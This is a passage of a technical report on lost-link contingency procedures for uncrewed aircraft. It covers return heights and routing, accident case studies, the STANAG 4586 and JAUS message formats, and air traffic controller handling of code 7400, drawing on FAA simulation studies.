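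The procedure should state the limit as an amount of fuel, in this case 177 kg, because nobody knows beforehand when the link will fail. If it fails later in the flight, with 200 kg aboard, the aircraft can hold for only 23 minutes. A stored instruction to hold for two hours would leave it with 80 kg for a flight that needs at least 120 kg. The Shadow filing sets no fuel condition on its one-hour hold, so throughout the mission the crew must keep enough fuel to fly to the holding point and circle for an hour.

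The X10 makes the equivalent calculation during the flight, estimating the battery charge it needs to get home from its present altitude and distance. An operator in contact with the aircraft can cancel the return this triggers and keep flying, but the aircraft may then have too little charge to get back.

### Terrain, return height and people below

The X10's return height can be set as "absolute", measured from the launch point, or "relative", measured from the drone's height when the return begins. In Skydio's example, the return height is set to 32 feet and the drone is at 20 feet. It climbs 12 feet and returns at 32 feet under the absolute setting, but climbs 32 feet and returns at 52 feet under the relative one. The default is absolute, at 200 feet.

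Both settings can cause problems. Suppose a drone has crossed a ridge 230 feet higher than the launch point and is now at 150 feet on the far side. Under the default, it climbs to 200 feet and flies back toward the ridge, whose crest is 30 feet higher, relying on its cameras to avoid it. A relative height of 200 feet would take it to 350 feet and over the crest. But over flat ground, the same setting would take a drone at 300 feet up to 500, above the 400 feet that the US rule for small commercial drones normally allows.

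The climb can itself cause a collision. CHIRP discusses a drone flown near power lines that appears from its logs to have hit something after the pilot pressed the return button. From a distance, a pilot can hardly judge whether a climbing drone will clear a cable. In another British case, an operator at Bristol Docks pressed the button by mistake and the drone flew into a crane, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 313285*. These pilots started the return themselves, but a lost link can start the same manoeuvre when the pilot cannot stop it.

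If a drone loses its link while inspecting the underside of a bridge, climbing would take it into the deck. Skydio offers a setting called "Backtrack", off by default, that returns the drone along the path it has already flown, which it has at least shown to be passable. If the drone can't backtrack, it climbs and flies over obstacles instead.

For larger aircraft, planners set the route home in advance. Global Hawk planners must check that routes to divert and emergency airfields clear obstacles and keep flight over populated areas to a minimum. A detour around a town is usually worth the extra fuel, as a rough example shows. Suppose a crash in a town has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting someone, and a crash on farmland 1 in 10,000. The direct route home crosses 10 km of town, and the detour crosses 20 km of farmland. If the aircraft is equally likely to fail on any kilometre, the detour carries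 one-fiftieth of the risk to people. At 60 metres per second, the extra 10 km takes less than three minutes.

Planners also have to allow for an engine failure while the link is lost. After an engine failure, a Global Hawk has about 45 minutes of battery power for controlled flight. Under its manual, the whole route should therefore stay within 150 nautical miles of an approved emergency airfield, as far as practical. If the link is also lost, the aircraft can use only the airfields already stored.

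When the contingency route is a detour instead of a straight line, the aircraft needs a point at which to join it. Always flying to the first waypoint may take it over the town, while flying to the nearest may take it across a ridge. Unless the aircraft can plan its own route in flight, the operator has to keep moving the entry point as the mission proceeds.

### When the stored home or route is wrong

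A home point can be wrong from the start. On 27 September 2016, a pilot flew a Vapor 55, a 25-kilogram uncrewed helicopter, from a beach at Ballina in New South Wales. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) traces its loss to a map coordinate with the wrong hemisphere. The pilot had loaded a map picture into the ground control station and set its position by entering coordinates for two corners. The software's default for latitude was north, and the south-eastern corner ended up in the northern hemisphere. When the pilot then dragged the home icon to its place on the picture, the software stored a position in the Coral Sea Islands, about 1,200 km north of the beach.

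The flight was uneventful while the pilot flew by hand. After about seven minutes the data link failed, and the helicopter climbed to 154 feet and headed for its stored home position. The ATSB gives the delay after the link failed as 30 seconds in its narrative and 2 seconds in its description of the system. Searchers never found the helicopter. The pilot and an observer had reported checking the latitude, longitude and altitude of every waypoint before take-off.

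The ground station had a page showing the planned distance and flight time, which could have exposed the mistake, but the operator's checks didn't include that page. To reach that home point within its maximum flight time of 60 minutes, the helicopter would have had to fly at roughly the speed of sound. Checking that the aircraft can reach its home point catches this sort of error more reliably than rereading coordinates, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing one wrong letter.

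Other routes are correct when written but later go out of date. New obstacles appear and runways close, so Air Combat Command requires a yearly review of mission plans and calls for re-evaluating primary and divert airfields every two years and emergency airfields every three. Changes during a flight are harder to catch. If a drone launches from a boat drifting at two knots, its home point is more than a kilometre from the boat after 20 minutes.

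The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of an MQ-9A lost on 6 May 2017 describes a contingency route that became outdated when control passed between crews. One crew had flown the mission by satellite and passed the aircraft to a second crew near the airfield, who were to land it by direct radio. Each crew had its own contingency route, called an emergency mission. The first crew's led from the distant mission area back towards the airfield. On the way home, that crew had moved the route's entry point forward several times but had not deleted the waypoints behind the aircraft.

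The landing pilot tried to send his own route about two minutes after taking over. His display briefly showed a message that the route was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. He later changed the route's altitude and entry point, but there is no evidence that he sent the whole route again. The landing crew also switched off the satellite modem, a common way to get ahead on the checklist, so the first crew could not take the aircraft back.

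On the approach, another MQ-9A transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the downlink. The crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing, so they followed the emergency procedure and switched off the uplink, which was meant to start a route they knew. Instead the aircraft climbed and flew away from the airfield, towards the first waypoint of the old route. The manufacturer reviewed the data and found that the pilot had set the entry point to waypoint one without uploading a new route, so the aircraft apparently applied the new entry point to the old route.

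The first several waypoints on that list also included commands to turn off the transmitters that the landing crew needed, which was standard practice for the mission area. The crew tried other antenna settings and a second ground station without success. The aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly out and back, and it crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. The loss was $10.3 million.

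The investigators named the interference and the failed upload as the causes, and the early modem shutdown and the undeleted waypoints as contributing factors. Designers of such systems can learn as much from the message on the display. It indicated that the ground station was transmitting the route, but the pilot needed to know which route the aircraft held. If the aircraft had been required to send back its stored route for comparison before the crew could complete the handover, the mismatch would have shown up about 20 minutes before the downlink failed.

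Reading the route back once doesn't protect against a fault that develops later. On an MQ-1B Predator lost in January 2016, a computer memory problem probably corrupted the emergency mission during the flight. When the command link failed, the aircraft headed for a waypoint and altitude that nobody had planned. The U.S. Air Force found that it descended gradually until it hit the ground.

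## Writing the procedure in a standard format: STANAG 4586 and others

Once the procedure's author has chosen a response and planned its route, the operator has to enter both at a ground control station, which must send them in a format the aircraft can store. Manufacturers long used their own formats, so a station built for one country's aircraft usually couldn't load a contingency route into another's. NATO calls these isolated designs "stove pipe" systems. Its standardisation agreement STANAG 4586 is meant to let one country's control station fly another country's aircraft.

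The third edition, NATO's *STANAG 4586 (Ed. 3), Standardization Agreement* (2012), is dated 9 November 2012, and a draft of it defines the messages field by field. The fourth and current edition, *STANAG-4586* (2017), followed on 5 April 2017. It is only seven pages long, and NATO keeps the interface definitions in a companion publication, AEP-84. NATO's *Implementation Guidelines for AEP-84* (2017) are another 548 pages. For programmers, AEP-84 is the right source of message numbers and fields, since those in the draft may differ.

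### A core, a module and the messages between them

The operator works at the core control system, which is the same for every aircraft. A vehicle-specific module, usually supplied by the aircraft's manufacturer, translates between the core and one type of aircraft. The core and the module exchange a set of standard messages called the data link interface. Despite its name, this interface is separate from the radio link.

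The module can be on the ground, in the aircraft or partly in each. It handles anything that needs exact timing, because the interface doesn't guarantee how quickly a message arrives. If a new type of aircraft needs a module on the ground, that module has to be installed and checked on each control system that will fly the aircraft. An aircraft that uses the standard messages itself, over a standard radio, doesn't need a module.

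A station can have more or less control over an aircraft, and NATO divides this into five levels of interoperability:

- Level 1: receiving sensor data indirectly, through another system.
- Level 2: receiving sensor data directly from the aircraft.
- Level 3: controlling and monitoring the payload, such as a camera.
- Level 4: controlling and monitoring the aircraft, except for launch and recovery.
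- Level 5: controlling and monitoring launch and recovery.

The levels are independent, so one crew can steer the camera while another flies the aircraft. The draft defines no standard messages just for level 5. Launch and recovery depend on functions specific to each aircraft, apart from a few basic modes such as "launch" and "autoland engage". A procedure that ends in a landing therefore relies on the least standardised part of the system.

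### Sending a route and its alternatives

NATO's glossary treats the lost-link procedure as part of the mission plan. During planning, the operator selects the automatic recovery actions, which the glossary calls "rules of safety", according to how much priority emergency action should have over the mission.

In an invented example, a patrol aircraft takes off from an airfield south of a town, flies around the town's western side and patrols a stretch of river to the north. If it loses its link, it should hold over farmland for 12 minutes and then return around the same side of the town. Its manufacturer built it to treat a lost link as "contingency A", one of two contingency types in the draft.

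The operator sends the plan as follows, with NATO's message numbers in brackets:

1. A mission upload command (13000), set to "clear mission", removes the old plan.
2. Two route messages (13001) give each route a name, a first waypoint and a type. The patrol starts at waypoint 1 and has the type "flight". The way home starts at waypoint 101 and has the type "contingency A".
3. Seven position waypoint messages (13002) give the places, altitudes and speeds, and the order in which to fly them.
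4. A loiter waypoint message (13003) adds a hold at waypoint 101: a circle with a radius of 300 metres, flown for 720 seconds.
5. A second upload command, set to "load mission", marks the end of the list. The module converts the plan into the aircraft's own format and loads it.
6. Status messages (14000) report progress, request any missing waypoint and finally show the upload as complete or rejected.
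7. A third upload command, set to "download mission", makes the aircraft send back the routes and waypoints it has stored.

The position waypoint messages link the two routes:

| Waypoint | Place | Next waypoint | Contingency waypoint A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the airfield | 2 | 103 |
| 2 | Bend west of the town | 3 | 102 |
| 3 | West end of the patrol | 4 | 101 |
| 4 | East end of the patrol | 3 | 101 |
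| 101 | Hold over farmland north-west of the town | 102 | 0 |
| 102 | Bend west of the town | 103 | 0 |
| 103 | Over the airfield | 0 | 0 |

In normal flight, the aircraft follows the "next waypoint" column and shuttles between waypoints 3 and 4 until the operator recalls it. If the link fails while the aircraft is over the river, the aircraft flies to waypoint 101, holds there, and then continues through 102 to 103.

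The last column gives each waypoint its own entry point to the contingency route, so the right one takes effect as the aircraft moves along. The crew of the MQ-9A that crashed in May 2017 had to keep moving the entry point by hand during the flight, which contributed to the crash.

The field's definition doesn't specify whether an aircraft flying from waypoint 2 to waypoint 3 should use the value stored with the waypoint behind it or the one ahead. In the example, both values are safe, because 102 takes the aircraft back along the leg it has just flown and 101 takes it to the hold. If the author had entered 103 for waypoint 2, an aircraft using that value could have turned near the river and flown straight over the town to the airfield. An author who can't find out which value the aircraft uses should make both safe from every point on the leg.

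The two upload commands in steps 1 and 7 address other faults from the same accident. Clearing the mission removes old waypoints, which the MQ-9A's first crew had left in place. Setting a route's first waypoint to zero deletes the route's definition but leaves its waypoints stored, so it isn't enough. Downloading the mission lets the crew compare the aircraft's stored plan with the one they meant to send. NATO lists verifying the upload as a common preflight function. Crews should also repeat this check when one station hands the aircraft to another, because the MQ-9A's route became outdated in the air.

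### Valid values that make a bad plan

The format can store a latitude or longitude to within about a centimetre, but a precise coordinate can still be wrong. The draft requires receiving software to reject values outside the permitted range. The Vapor 55's mistaken home point would have passed that check, because a point in the Coral Sea has a valid latitude and longitude.

Altitudes have a similar problem. Each waypoint's altitude is given as a number and a reference, which can be standard air pressure, local air pressure, the ground below or WGS-84, the mathematical model of the Earth's surface that satellite navigation uses. If the ground is 200 metres above the WGS-84 surface, an aircraft at an altitude of 300 metres clears it by 300 metres when the reference is the ground, and by 100 metres when the reference is WGS-84. Both references are valid entries, so a person or a terrain check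 has to catch a wrong choice.

Zero needs particular care because its meaning changes from field to field:

- As a contingency waypoint, it means that the aircraft "will continue with the planned mission".
- As a next waypoint, it marks the end of the route.
- As a hold time, it means hold indefinitely.

If the contingency entries for waypoints 3 and 4 in the example had been left at zero, the aircraft would have kept flying back and forth along the river after losing its link, until another built-in rule took over or its fuel ran out. A zero hold time at waypoint 101 would have kept it circling there instead.

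The zero after waypoint 103 ends the route over the airfield, but its definition doesn't cover what the aircraft does next. One type might circle and another might land, so the author also has to check this for the particular aircraft.

Waypoints can also trigger actions. An airframe action message (13005) can switch the lights or the primary and secondary data links on or off as the aircraft sets out for a given waypoint. A military crew may want the links off to keep radio silence over a mission area, but on a contingency route the same command can shut off the links through which the crew might regain control. The MQ-9A's old route contained commands of this kind. Anyone reviewing a contingency route has to check the actions attached to its waypoints as well as their positions.

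### Commands still in effect when the link fails

Some of the operator's last commands can affect the flight after the link is lost. The operating mode message (2001) sets how the aircraft steers, for example by waypoints, in a loiter or under automatic landing control. The draft leaves the details of each mode to the manufacturer, and its list of standard modes includes neither "lost link" nor "return home". The operator can still fly the example's contingency route by selecting waypoint mode and commanding waypoint 101. This tests the route, but not whether losing the link would start it.

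A separate message, number 2003, determines whether altitude, speed and course come from the stored plan or from the operator's manual commands. Suppose the operator has lowered the patrol aircraft to 200 metres to look under a cloud, and the contingency route is at 600 metres. If altitude is set to "manual/override", the commanded altitude always comes from the operator's steering message. The definition has no exception for a contingency route, so the aircraft could fly home at 200 metres unless its own lost-link logic cancels the override. The draft also offers an override that ends at the next waypoint or loiter point, which would limit the problem to the first leg. This is safer when the terrain on the way home is higher than under the patrol.

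An operator can order an immediate hold with the loiter configuration message (2004), which sets the hold's shape, size, direction, altitude and speed. The message has no field for duration, because the operator is expected to end the hold. If the link fails during such a hold, the aircraft needs some other instruction to leave. The loiter waypoint message used in the example includes a time limit for the hold, so it suits a stored procedure better.

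For a route flown from a ship, the waypoints can be set relative to a reference point that the station updates as the ship moves (2006). This deals with the drifting home point described earlier, but only while the link works. Once the link is lost, the aircraft has only the last reference point it received, even though the ship keeps moving.

The flight termination message (2005) has to arrive twice, first to arm the system and then to execute the termination. This protects against a single mistaken command, but the author should find out what the aircraft does if the link fails after the first message. Neither message can arrive during a complete loss of the uplink, and the waypoint messages have no standard action for termination, so the author would need an aircraft-specific code to end a hold with a parachute, as the Shadow does.

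### A heartbeat that may never cross the radio

The standard has a heartbeat message (16002), which lets the core and the module each check that the other is running. Apart from a field showing which data are present, it contains only a time stamp. It doesn't specify a timeout.

If the module is on the ground, this heartbeat doesn't test the control link. The core and module may be two computers in the same room, joined by a cable, so they can keep exchanging heartbeats after the radio has failed. The aircraft then has to detect the loss through its own radio equipment, and the station has to rely on separate reports of the link's condition. If the module is in the aircraft, the heartbeat travels over the radio link, and its absence can indicate that the link is lost.

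NATO specifies a way to synchronise the clocks of the core and the module to within about 10 milliseconds. A receiver could then easily spot a delay like the seven seconds on Honeywell's C-band link, if its software compares the time stamp with its own clock.

Messages can also be lost between the core and the module, because they use a network protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery. The sender can request an acknowledgement for important ones. An acknowledgement is stronger evidence of delivery than a notice that the station is transmitting, which was all the MQ-9A's second crew saw. But if the module is on the ground, an acknowledgement from it may show only that the message got that far. The crew has to download the stored mission to check what reached the aircraft.

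### The same plan on two aircraft

NATO's draft divides flight functions into those common to all aircraft and those specific to each. It classes "Lost Link Strategy" as aircraft-specific, both when the operator prepares it before the flight and when the aircraft executes it. The standard therefore sets the format for a contingency route, while the aircraft's designers and operators decide much of what happens when the link fails.

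This matters most for the trigger, because the route and waypoint messages name contingencies A and B without defining them and have no field for the timeout. Suppose a second type of aircraft treats an engine problem as contingency A and a lost link as contingency B. It can accept the patrol plan without an error, but if every contingency B entry in the plan is zero, it will continue its patrol after losing its link. A crew that has flown only the first type would expect it to go to the farmland and hold.

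It makes sense to let the response vary by aircraft, because the Shadow and the X10 need such different places to land that a single compulsory response would suit one of them badly. But this reason doesn't apply to the names of the triggers. Reserving one contingency type for a lost link would prevent the mistake in the example and still let each aircraft respond in its own way.

Aircraft also differ in which parts of the format they support. The module reports unsupported messages and fields to the core, so a station can detect, for example, that an aircraft ignores contingency B. For settings with no standard field, the module can supply its own screen. The core displays this screen but can't interpret or change the values on it. If a lost-link timeout entered there conflicts with the rest of the plan, the core doesn't warn the operator.

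Standard messages therefore make it easier to move a plan between aircraft, but someone still has to check what each aircraft will do with it, even if the system has passed formal conformance tests. NATO's *Conformance Test Criteria for AEP-84* (2017) cover whether a control system and its components follow the standard at a chosen level of interoperability, so a system could pass and still carry a contingency route over a town.

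### Activities with conditions

The example plan is a fixed list of places. NATO's draft also lets the operator send activities that depend on conditions, called constraints. Many command messages have an activity number. If it is zero, the aircraft acts on the command immediately. Otherwise, the command is part of a set that the aircraft carries out when the constraints allow.

The exchange works like this:

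1. The core sends the activities, each with its own number.
2. It sends one or more constraints for each activity (36000), followed by a message that the list is complete (36002).
3. The aircraft or its module answers every constraint, reporting whether it can comply (36001).
4. It reports the status of the activities whose constraints it can satisfy (36200), and then marks the end of its answers (36003).
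5. During the flight, it reports completed activities (36100) and sends new answers if its ability to satisfy the constraints changes.

In NATO's example, an activity has to take place after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9, which requires two constraints that refer to the same activity. Each constraint has its own number, so if the aircraft can't satisfy one, the operator can see which one is preventing the activity.

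For a lost-link procedure, the answers before take-off are the most useful because the operator learns that a condition is impossible while there is still time to change it. If conditions change after the link has failed, the aircraft may drop an activity or add one it had ruled out, and the operator won't receive the update. Whoever writes the procedure therefore has to examine the combinations in advance, including what remains of the plan if the aircraft drops any one activity. The aircraft also has to be able to test every constraint without the ground.

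Some aircraft support only immediate commands, while others can work out the order of the waypoints themselves, a step towards onboard planning.

### JAUS and open-source autopilots

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) is a family of message standards from the engineering body SAE International. It takes a more direct approach to lost links. In OpenJAUS's *SetCommsLostPolicy*, one message contains a timeout in whole seconds and one of four responses:

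- Stop moving.
- Continue the mission.
- Move to a stored position.
- Retrace the path already taken.

A vehicle can report which of these it supports, according to OpenJAUS's *ReportCommsLostCapabilities* (2019). The operator can therefore find out before a mission whether, for instance, the vehicle can retrace its path.

Stopping is a simple fallback for a ground robot. A drone with rotors can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. The list doesn't include landing or flight termination, so an aircraft that used this message would need other instructions for the end of its flight.

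In the move-to-position response, the vehicle stops once it has travelled a set distance while trying to regain contact. If the stored position is 800 metres away and the limit is 500, the vehicle stops 300 metres short. A drone would then hover somewhere its operator may never have considered. Here too, a value that looks cautious has the opposite effect, because a limit of zero means no limit.

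The policy also has a second timeout, which sets how many seconds of communication with the previous controller count as regaining contact. The vehicle then either does nothing or stops, and neither option is an order to resume the mission. Requiring contact with the previous controller prevents an unrelated station's signal from ending the lost-link state, but it could cause trouble if the original station has broken down and a replacement has to take over. A crew with a backup station should therefore check how their system identifies that station.

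The two standards divide up a lost-link procedure differently. Shankar and colleagues wrote out the ArduCopter procedure, and the table compares its steps with the fields in NATO's mission messages (13000 to 13006) and in the JAUS policy message.

| Step in the ArduCopter procedure | NATO mission messages | JAUS policy message |
|---|---|---|
| Start after three seconds of silence | No field | Timeout of 3 |
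| Fly to a rally point | Contingency waypoint | Move to position |
| Hover there for five seconds | Loiter waypoint with a time limit | No field for the duration |
| Go home if the link is still down | Next waypoint | No second response |
| Accept the link after five seconds of contact | No field | Regained timeout of 5 |
| Resume the mission automatically | No field | No such option |
| Go home after the third recovery | No field | No field |

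STANAG 4586 messages can specify the drone's route, including different rally points for different parts of the mission. JAUS can specify when the procedure starts and when the link counts as restored, but it allows only one response. Neither standard provides a way to count repeated losses, so the drone could keep returning to the hill that blocks its signal unless its own software counted them. With either standard, whoever writes the procedure has to add the missing parts in vehicle-specific settings.

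PX4 has separate autopilot settings for how the drone responds to losing the handheld controller and losing the ground station, while the JAUS message has a single timeout and a single response for its controller. Separate settings make sense for a drone on a programmed route, which may not need the handheld controller but still depends on the ground station for changes to its plan. They also create the combinations described earlier, so the author has to check each setting alone and then what the drone does when both apply.

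## Telling air traffic control what the aircraft will do

A contingency route that avoids every town and ridge can still lead to a collision if controllers, who have to keep other aircraft off it, don't know where it goes. Suppose the cargo aircraft bound for Fort Worth Alliance loses its link and turns back at 240 knots, while a second aircraft follows 10 nautical miles behind at the same speed and altitude. The turn takes about a minute, during which the second aircraft comes 4 miles closer. The gap then shrinks by 8 miles a minute, so the two are less than 5 miles apart little more than a minute after the turn begins. In US en route airspace, that is a loss of separation unless they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller who knew about the turn four minutes ahead could have moved the second aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet.

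According to Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, reports of lost links in civil airspace include aircraft that left their assigned altitudes or changed heading unexpectedly. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop*, list what controllers told FAA researchers they want to know in such a case:

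- whether the transponder code shows that the link is lost;
- how long the link will have been gone before the code appears;
- where the aircraft will go;
- how long it will wait before it manoeuvres;
- what it will do if the link never returns.

Code 7400 settles only the first point. For the rest, the controller needs the procedure itself.

### When code 7400 appears

The code dates from October 2016, when the FAA's *UAS Lost Link* notice reserved it for uncrewed aircraft that had lost their control link. In April 2017 the FAA moved the notice's instructions into JO 7110.65, its standing order to controllers.

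Controllers don't normally see the digits. The en route computer system puts "LLNK" in the data block, the few lines of text beside the aircraft's symbol on the radar screen. The system common at approach facilities, which handle traffic around airports, puts "LL" there. Under the FAA order as it stood in May 2024, the controller then takes three steps:

1. Find the aircraft's lost-link procedure in its special airworthiness certificate or its certificate of waiver or authorisation, the document that permits the operation.
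2. Coordinate as required so that the aircraft can carry out the procedure.
3. Tell the operations supervisor or the controller in charge, when feasible, so that someone documents the event.

The FAA has since reissued the order, so anyone writing a procedure now should check the lost-link paragraph in the current edition, *JO 7110.65BB CHG 2* (2026), dated 22 January, or in any later change.

The controller coordinates by turning, climbing or descending the other aircraft under their control to clear a path, and by calling the controllers of the next sectors along the route so that they can do the same. Pilots flying visually may not be under a controller's direction, and have to see and avoid the uncrewed aircraft themselves.

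The certificate is a permit to fly, and the FAA never intended it to give controllers a route. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* that these certificates have no standard form, so a controller may have trouble finding the lost-link route quickly when it is needed. To make the procedures easier to find, a note in the order's section on *Beacon/ADS-B Systems* requires facilities to keep them, "in their simplest form", at the positions that handle uncrewed aircraft.

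Some aircraft don't send 7400. Under the FAA's manual for pilots, the *AIM* (2023), only aircraft capable of sending the code are expected to do so, and the note in the order lists the Global Hawk as one that still uses 7600. A controller who sees 7600 from an airliner expects the pilot to follow the radio-failure rule, but a Global Hawk sending the same code is flying its own stored route. The controller therefore has to know which type of aircraft is sending 7600 to predict its path.

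Code 7400 has spread slowly outside the United States. Britain has introduced it, but ICAO had not officially recognised it when Flightradar24 reported the British change. EASA added code 7601 to the European rules in 2025, but it is for radio failure in crewed aircraft. An operator whose contingency route crosses a border therefore can't assume that the controller on the other side will recognise 7400, and should agree on a signal beforehand with both countries' controllers.

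### How long a controller needs

In their en route study, Thompson and colleagues timed what happened between an aircraft's lost-link code and its turn. Ten working controllers from seven facilities each handled 14 half-hour runs in a simulated high-altitude sector in Oakland Center's airspace. They worked without the assistant who often sits beside an en route controller. In 12 of the runs, an aircraft lost its link and later turned onto a new route of seven fixes and airways.

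The researchers varied three things. The controller received the new route one or four minutes after code 7400 appeared. The aircraft turned two or four minutes after that. The route arrived in one of three ways: the pilot read it over the radio, a supervisor handed over a printed copy, or software sent it to the screen of the controller, who could accept it with a few clicks.

The controller has to enter the new route into the computer, however it arrives. The conflict-warning tool compares the expected paths of aircraft, and it uses the old route until the new one is entered. Entering the route also alerts the sectors the aircraft is about to reach. The table gives the average times, measured from when the controller received the route, and the controllers' ratings of each method.

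| How the route arrived | First entry in the computer | Final entry, after corrections | Effectiveness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's voice | 105 seconds | 228 seconds | 5.0 |
| Printed copy | 43 seconds | 110 seconds | 5.6 |
| Software | 58 seconds | 63 seconds | 8.8 |

When controllers had two minutes' notice, many aircraft turned before the controller had finished entering the route, especially when the pilot read it aloud. The pilot had to use a busy frequency, the controller had to write down seven elements and read them back, and either could make a mistake. Software removed most of this work, but one controller never entered the route because he didn't notice the small "T" that showed it had arrived. The researchers recommend adding a sound or a blinking signal.

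The report's summary suggests giving controllers the route within two minutes, but the experiment tested only waits of one and four minutes. Under the detailed recommendations, a wait of up to four minutes is acceptable and a shorter one is better. When the pilot delivered the route by voice, however, controllers rated overall safety higher after a four-minute wait (8.5 out of 10) than after a one-minute wait (6.9). Some said that one minute hadn't given them time to prepare, and a controller who is still clearing traffic may be unable to copy down a long route.

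The four minutes between delivery and turn are a minimum. Controllers finished nearly all entries within seven minutes, though the slowest took more than ten. The researchers suggest that a turn after about seven minutes would give controllers the best chance of being ready. They base this on entry times and stated preferences. No lost-link aircraft lost separation in any run, and the controllers' ratings did not clearly favour either of the two waits before the turn. Some controllers said the simulated traffic was easier than it can be at work, which would hide the benefit of a longer wait.

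While the controllers waited to learn the aircraft's route, their workload ratings were not reliably higher than in normal traffic. But they had a sheet that listed how long the wait would be and how they would receive the route, and they had only one lost-link aircraft to handle. A controller who sees 7400 and doesn't know whether anyone will call is worse off.

The aircraft also needs an unambiguous place to turn. The researchers considered having it turn after a set time, but then the controller couldn't tell exactly where the new route began and might have to enter it several times. They chose a named fix on the existing route, so the controller could enter the change as soon as it arrived. They timed each link failure so that the aircraft reached the fix at the right moment. Real failures aren't timed this way, so an aircraft that always turns at the next fix may be only a mile from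 it when the link fails.

Whoever writes the procedure can avoid this problem by having the aircraft turn at the first fix that is far enough ahead when code 7400 appears. At 240 knots, the fix must be at least 24 nautical miles ahead to allow two minutes for delivery and another four before the turn. Allowing seven minutes before the turn instead of four increases the distance to 36 nautical miles.

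The new routes involved no climb or descent, which kept the experiment simple but left some lost-link aircraft at the wrong altitude for their new route. A real procedure would need a safe way to change altitude as well as direction, and the controller would need to know when the altitude changes.

### Which manoeuvres disrupt other traffic

Fern and colleagues compared procedures already in use at the time. Twelve retired controllers, all with experience of the airspace, handled simulated traffic into Los Angeles while a slow aircraft modelled on the Predator crossed the sector. Each controller worked ten runs of 17 minutes, two for each of these conditions:

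- Nothing went wrong.
- The aircraft lost its link and turned back one minute later.
- It lost its link and turned back eight minutes later.
- It lost its link, stayed on its route, and returned to its planned altitude after one minute.
- It lost oil pressure and immediately descended about 10,000 feet to land at an air base inside the sector.

The researchers expected sudden, large manoeuvres to cause the most trouble, but found no statistically significant difference in losses of separation, the time and distance other aircraft flew, or workload. Controllers averaged 0.83 losses of separation per run when the aircraft turned back after one minute and 0.46 when it made the emergency landing, even though the landing took it down through several streams of traffic. They rated their workload highest in the runs where nothing went wrong.

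These results don't show that the procedures are harmless. The standard errors on those two averages were 0.27 and 0.13, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference. The experiment had no run without an uncrewed aircraft for comparison, and no deliberately disruptive procedure to test whether the measures could detect disruption. The pilot also stayed in voice contact and called the controller when the emergency began. With a large aircraft whose radio depends on the control link, the pilot would have to make that call by telephone.

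The controllers' preferences were clearer. On each of safety, efficiency and workload, they ranked staying on the route best, then turning back after eight minutes, then turning back after one minute, and the emergency landing last. They gave lower rankings to larger and more sudden manoeuvres.

In their terminal study, Thompson and colleagues tested whether the charts of standard departures, arrivals and approaches that pilots and controllers already use could also show the lost-link route. They added the lost-link instructions to the charts as notes. Ten controllers from nine approach facilities worked in pairs, one handling arrivals and the other departures, in a simplified version of the airspace around Oakland. None of them had handled uncrewed aircraft before. They worked 12 runs with lost links and three without.

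Even with the charts, how hard the aircraft was to fit into traffic depended on whether it landed with or against the flow. An arriving aircraft that continued to its planned runway disturbed traffic so little that controllers ranked the case just behind normal traffic for ease. They ranked a landing against the flow as the hardest case, harder than two lost links at once. In that scenario, the operator had filed an arrival for a forecast east flow, but after the link failed, the wind shifted and the airport began using its runways in the other direction. The aircraft followed its stored approach and landed with a light tailwind. Controllers held departures on the ground to make room, and an average of 19.9 aircraft took off per run, compared with 26.6 when the lost-link aircraft continued with the flow.

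The controllers knew exactly what the aircraft would do, but that action was wrong. The charts included an instruction for a tailwind beyond the aircraft's limit, though no run tested it and a light tailwind wouldn't have triggered it.

The pairs also handled aircraft that lost the link just after take-off and came back to land. In half of these runs, the aircraft flew one turn in a hold before joining the arrivals, to give controllers more time. There were five losses of separation with the hold, none involving an aircraft that had lost its link, and eight without it, involving three such aircraft. These numbers are too small for statistical analysis. The controllers ranked the version with the hold as slightly harder, and a holding aircraft that nobody can interrupt is also an obstacle over a busy airport.

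All ten controllers agreed that charts were a workable way to communicate lost-link procedures. They had the charts on a screen above their positions but rarely looked at them, because they could still ask the pilot by radio. The experiment is therefore good evidence that controllers can work with published lost-link routes, but much weaker evidence that they would find the route on a chart after losing contact with the pilot.

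### The same rule from four directions

Sakakeeny and colleagues flew simulated cargo aircraft through recorded traffic around Dallas and Fort Worth to see how much traffic a lost-link route would meet on a real morning. They used about 4,700 flights from 18 January 2022 and simulated eleven Cessna Caravans, ten minutes apart, on each of nine routes to Fort Worth Alliance. Four routes copied ordinary arrivals from four directions, and one was a detour. The other four followed the published guidance for an aircraft that isn't yet on a standard arrival route, which sends it directly to the start of the approach, north-west of the city.

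No controllers took part, and the recorded aircraft couldn't move out of the way. The researchers counted how many different aircraft came too close to each Caravan, meaning within 1,000 feet vertically and a set distance horizontally. A controller would have had to move each of these aircraft, or its pilot would have had to avoid the Caravan. The table gives the median count for each set of eleven flights, using the horizontal distances that apply near airports (3 nautical miles) and en route (5 nautical miles).

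| Arriving from | Ordinary route, 3 miles | Lost-link rule, 3 miles | Ordinary route, 5 miles | Lost-link rule, 5 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubbock (north-west) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Austin (south-west) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Little Rock (north-east) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Shreveport (south-east) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The rule takes aircraft coming from three directions around the busiest airspace. But the straight line from Shreveport to the start of the approach crosses all of it and passes directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International. That route is easy to predict but about the worst one available. The detour, which stayed south and west of the area before turning north, cut the median from 6 to 3 at the shorter distance and from 8 to 4 at the longer one. It also cut the time the aircraft spent within 30 miles of the international airport from 29 minutes to less than seven.

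The risk depends on timing as well as geography. On the same route, one flight could meet no conflicting aircraft and another could meet eight, depending on when each arrived. A procedure fixed months in advance can avoid airspace that is usually busy, but it can't time the flight for a short lull in traffic.

### One procedure for everyone?

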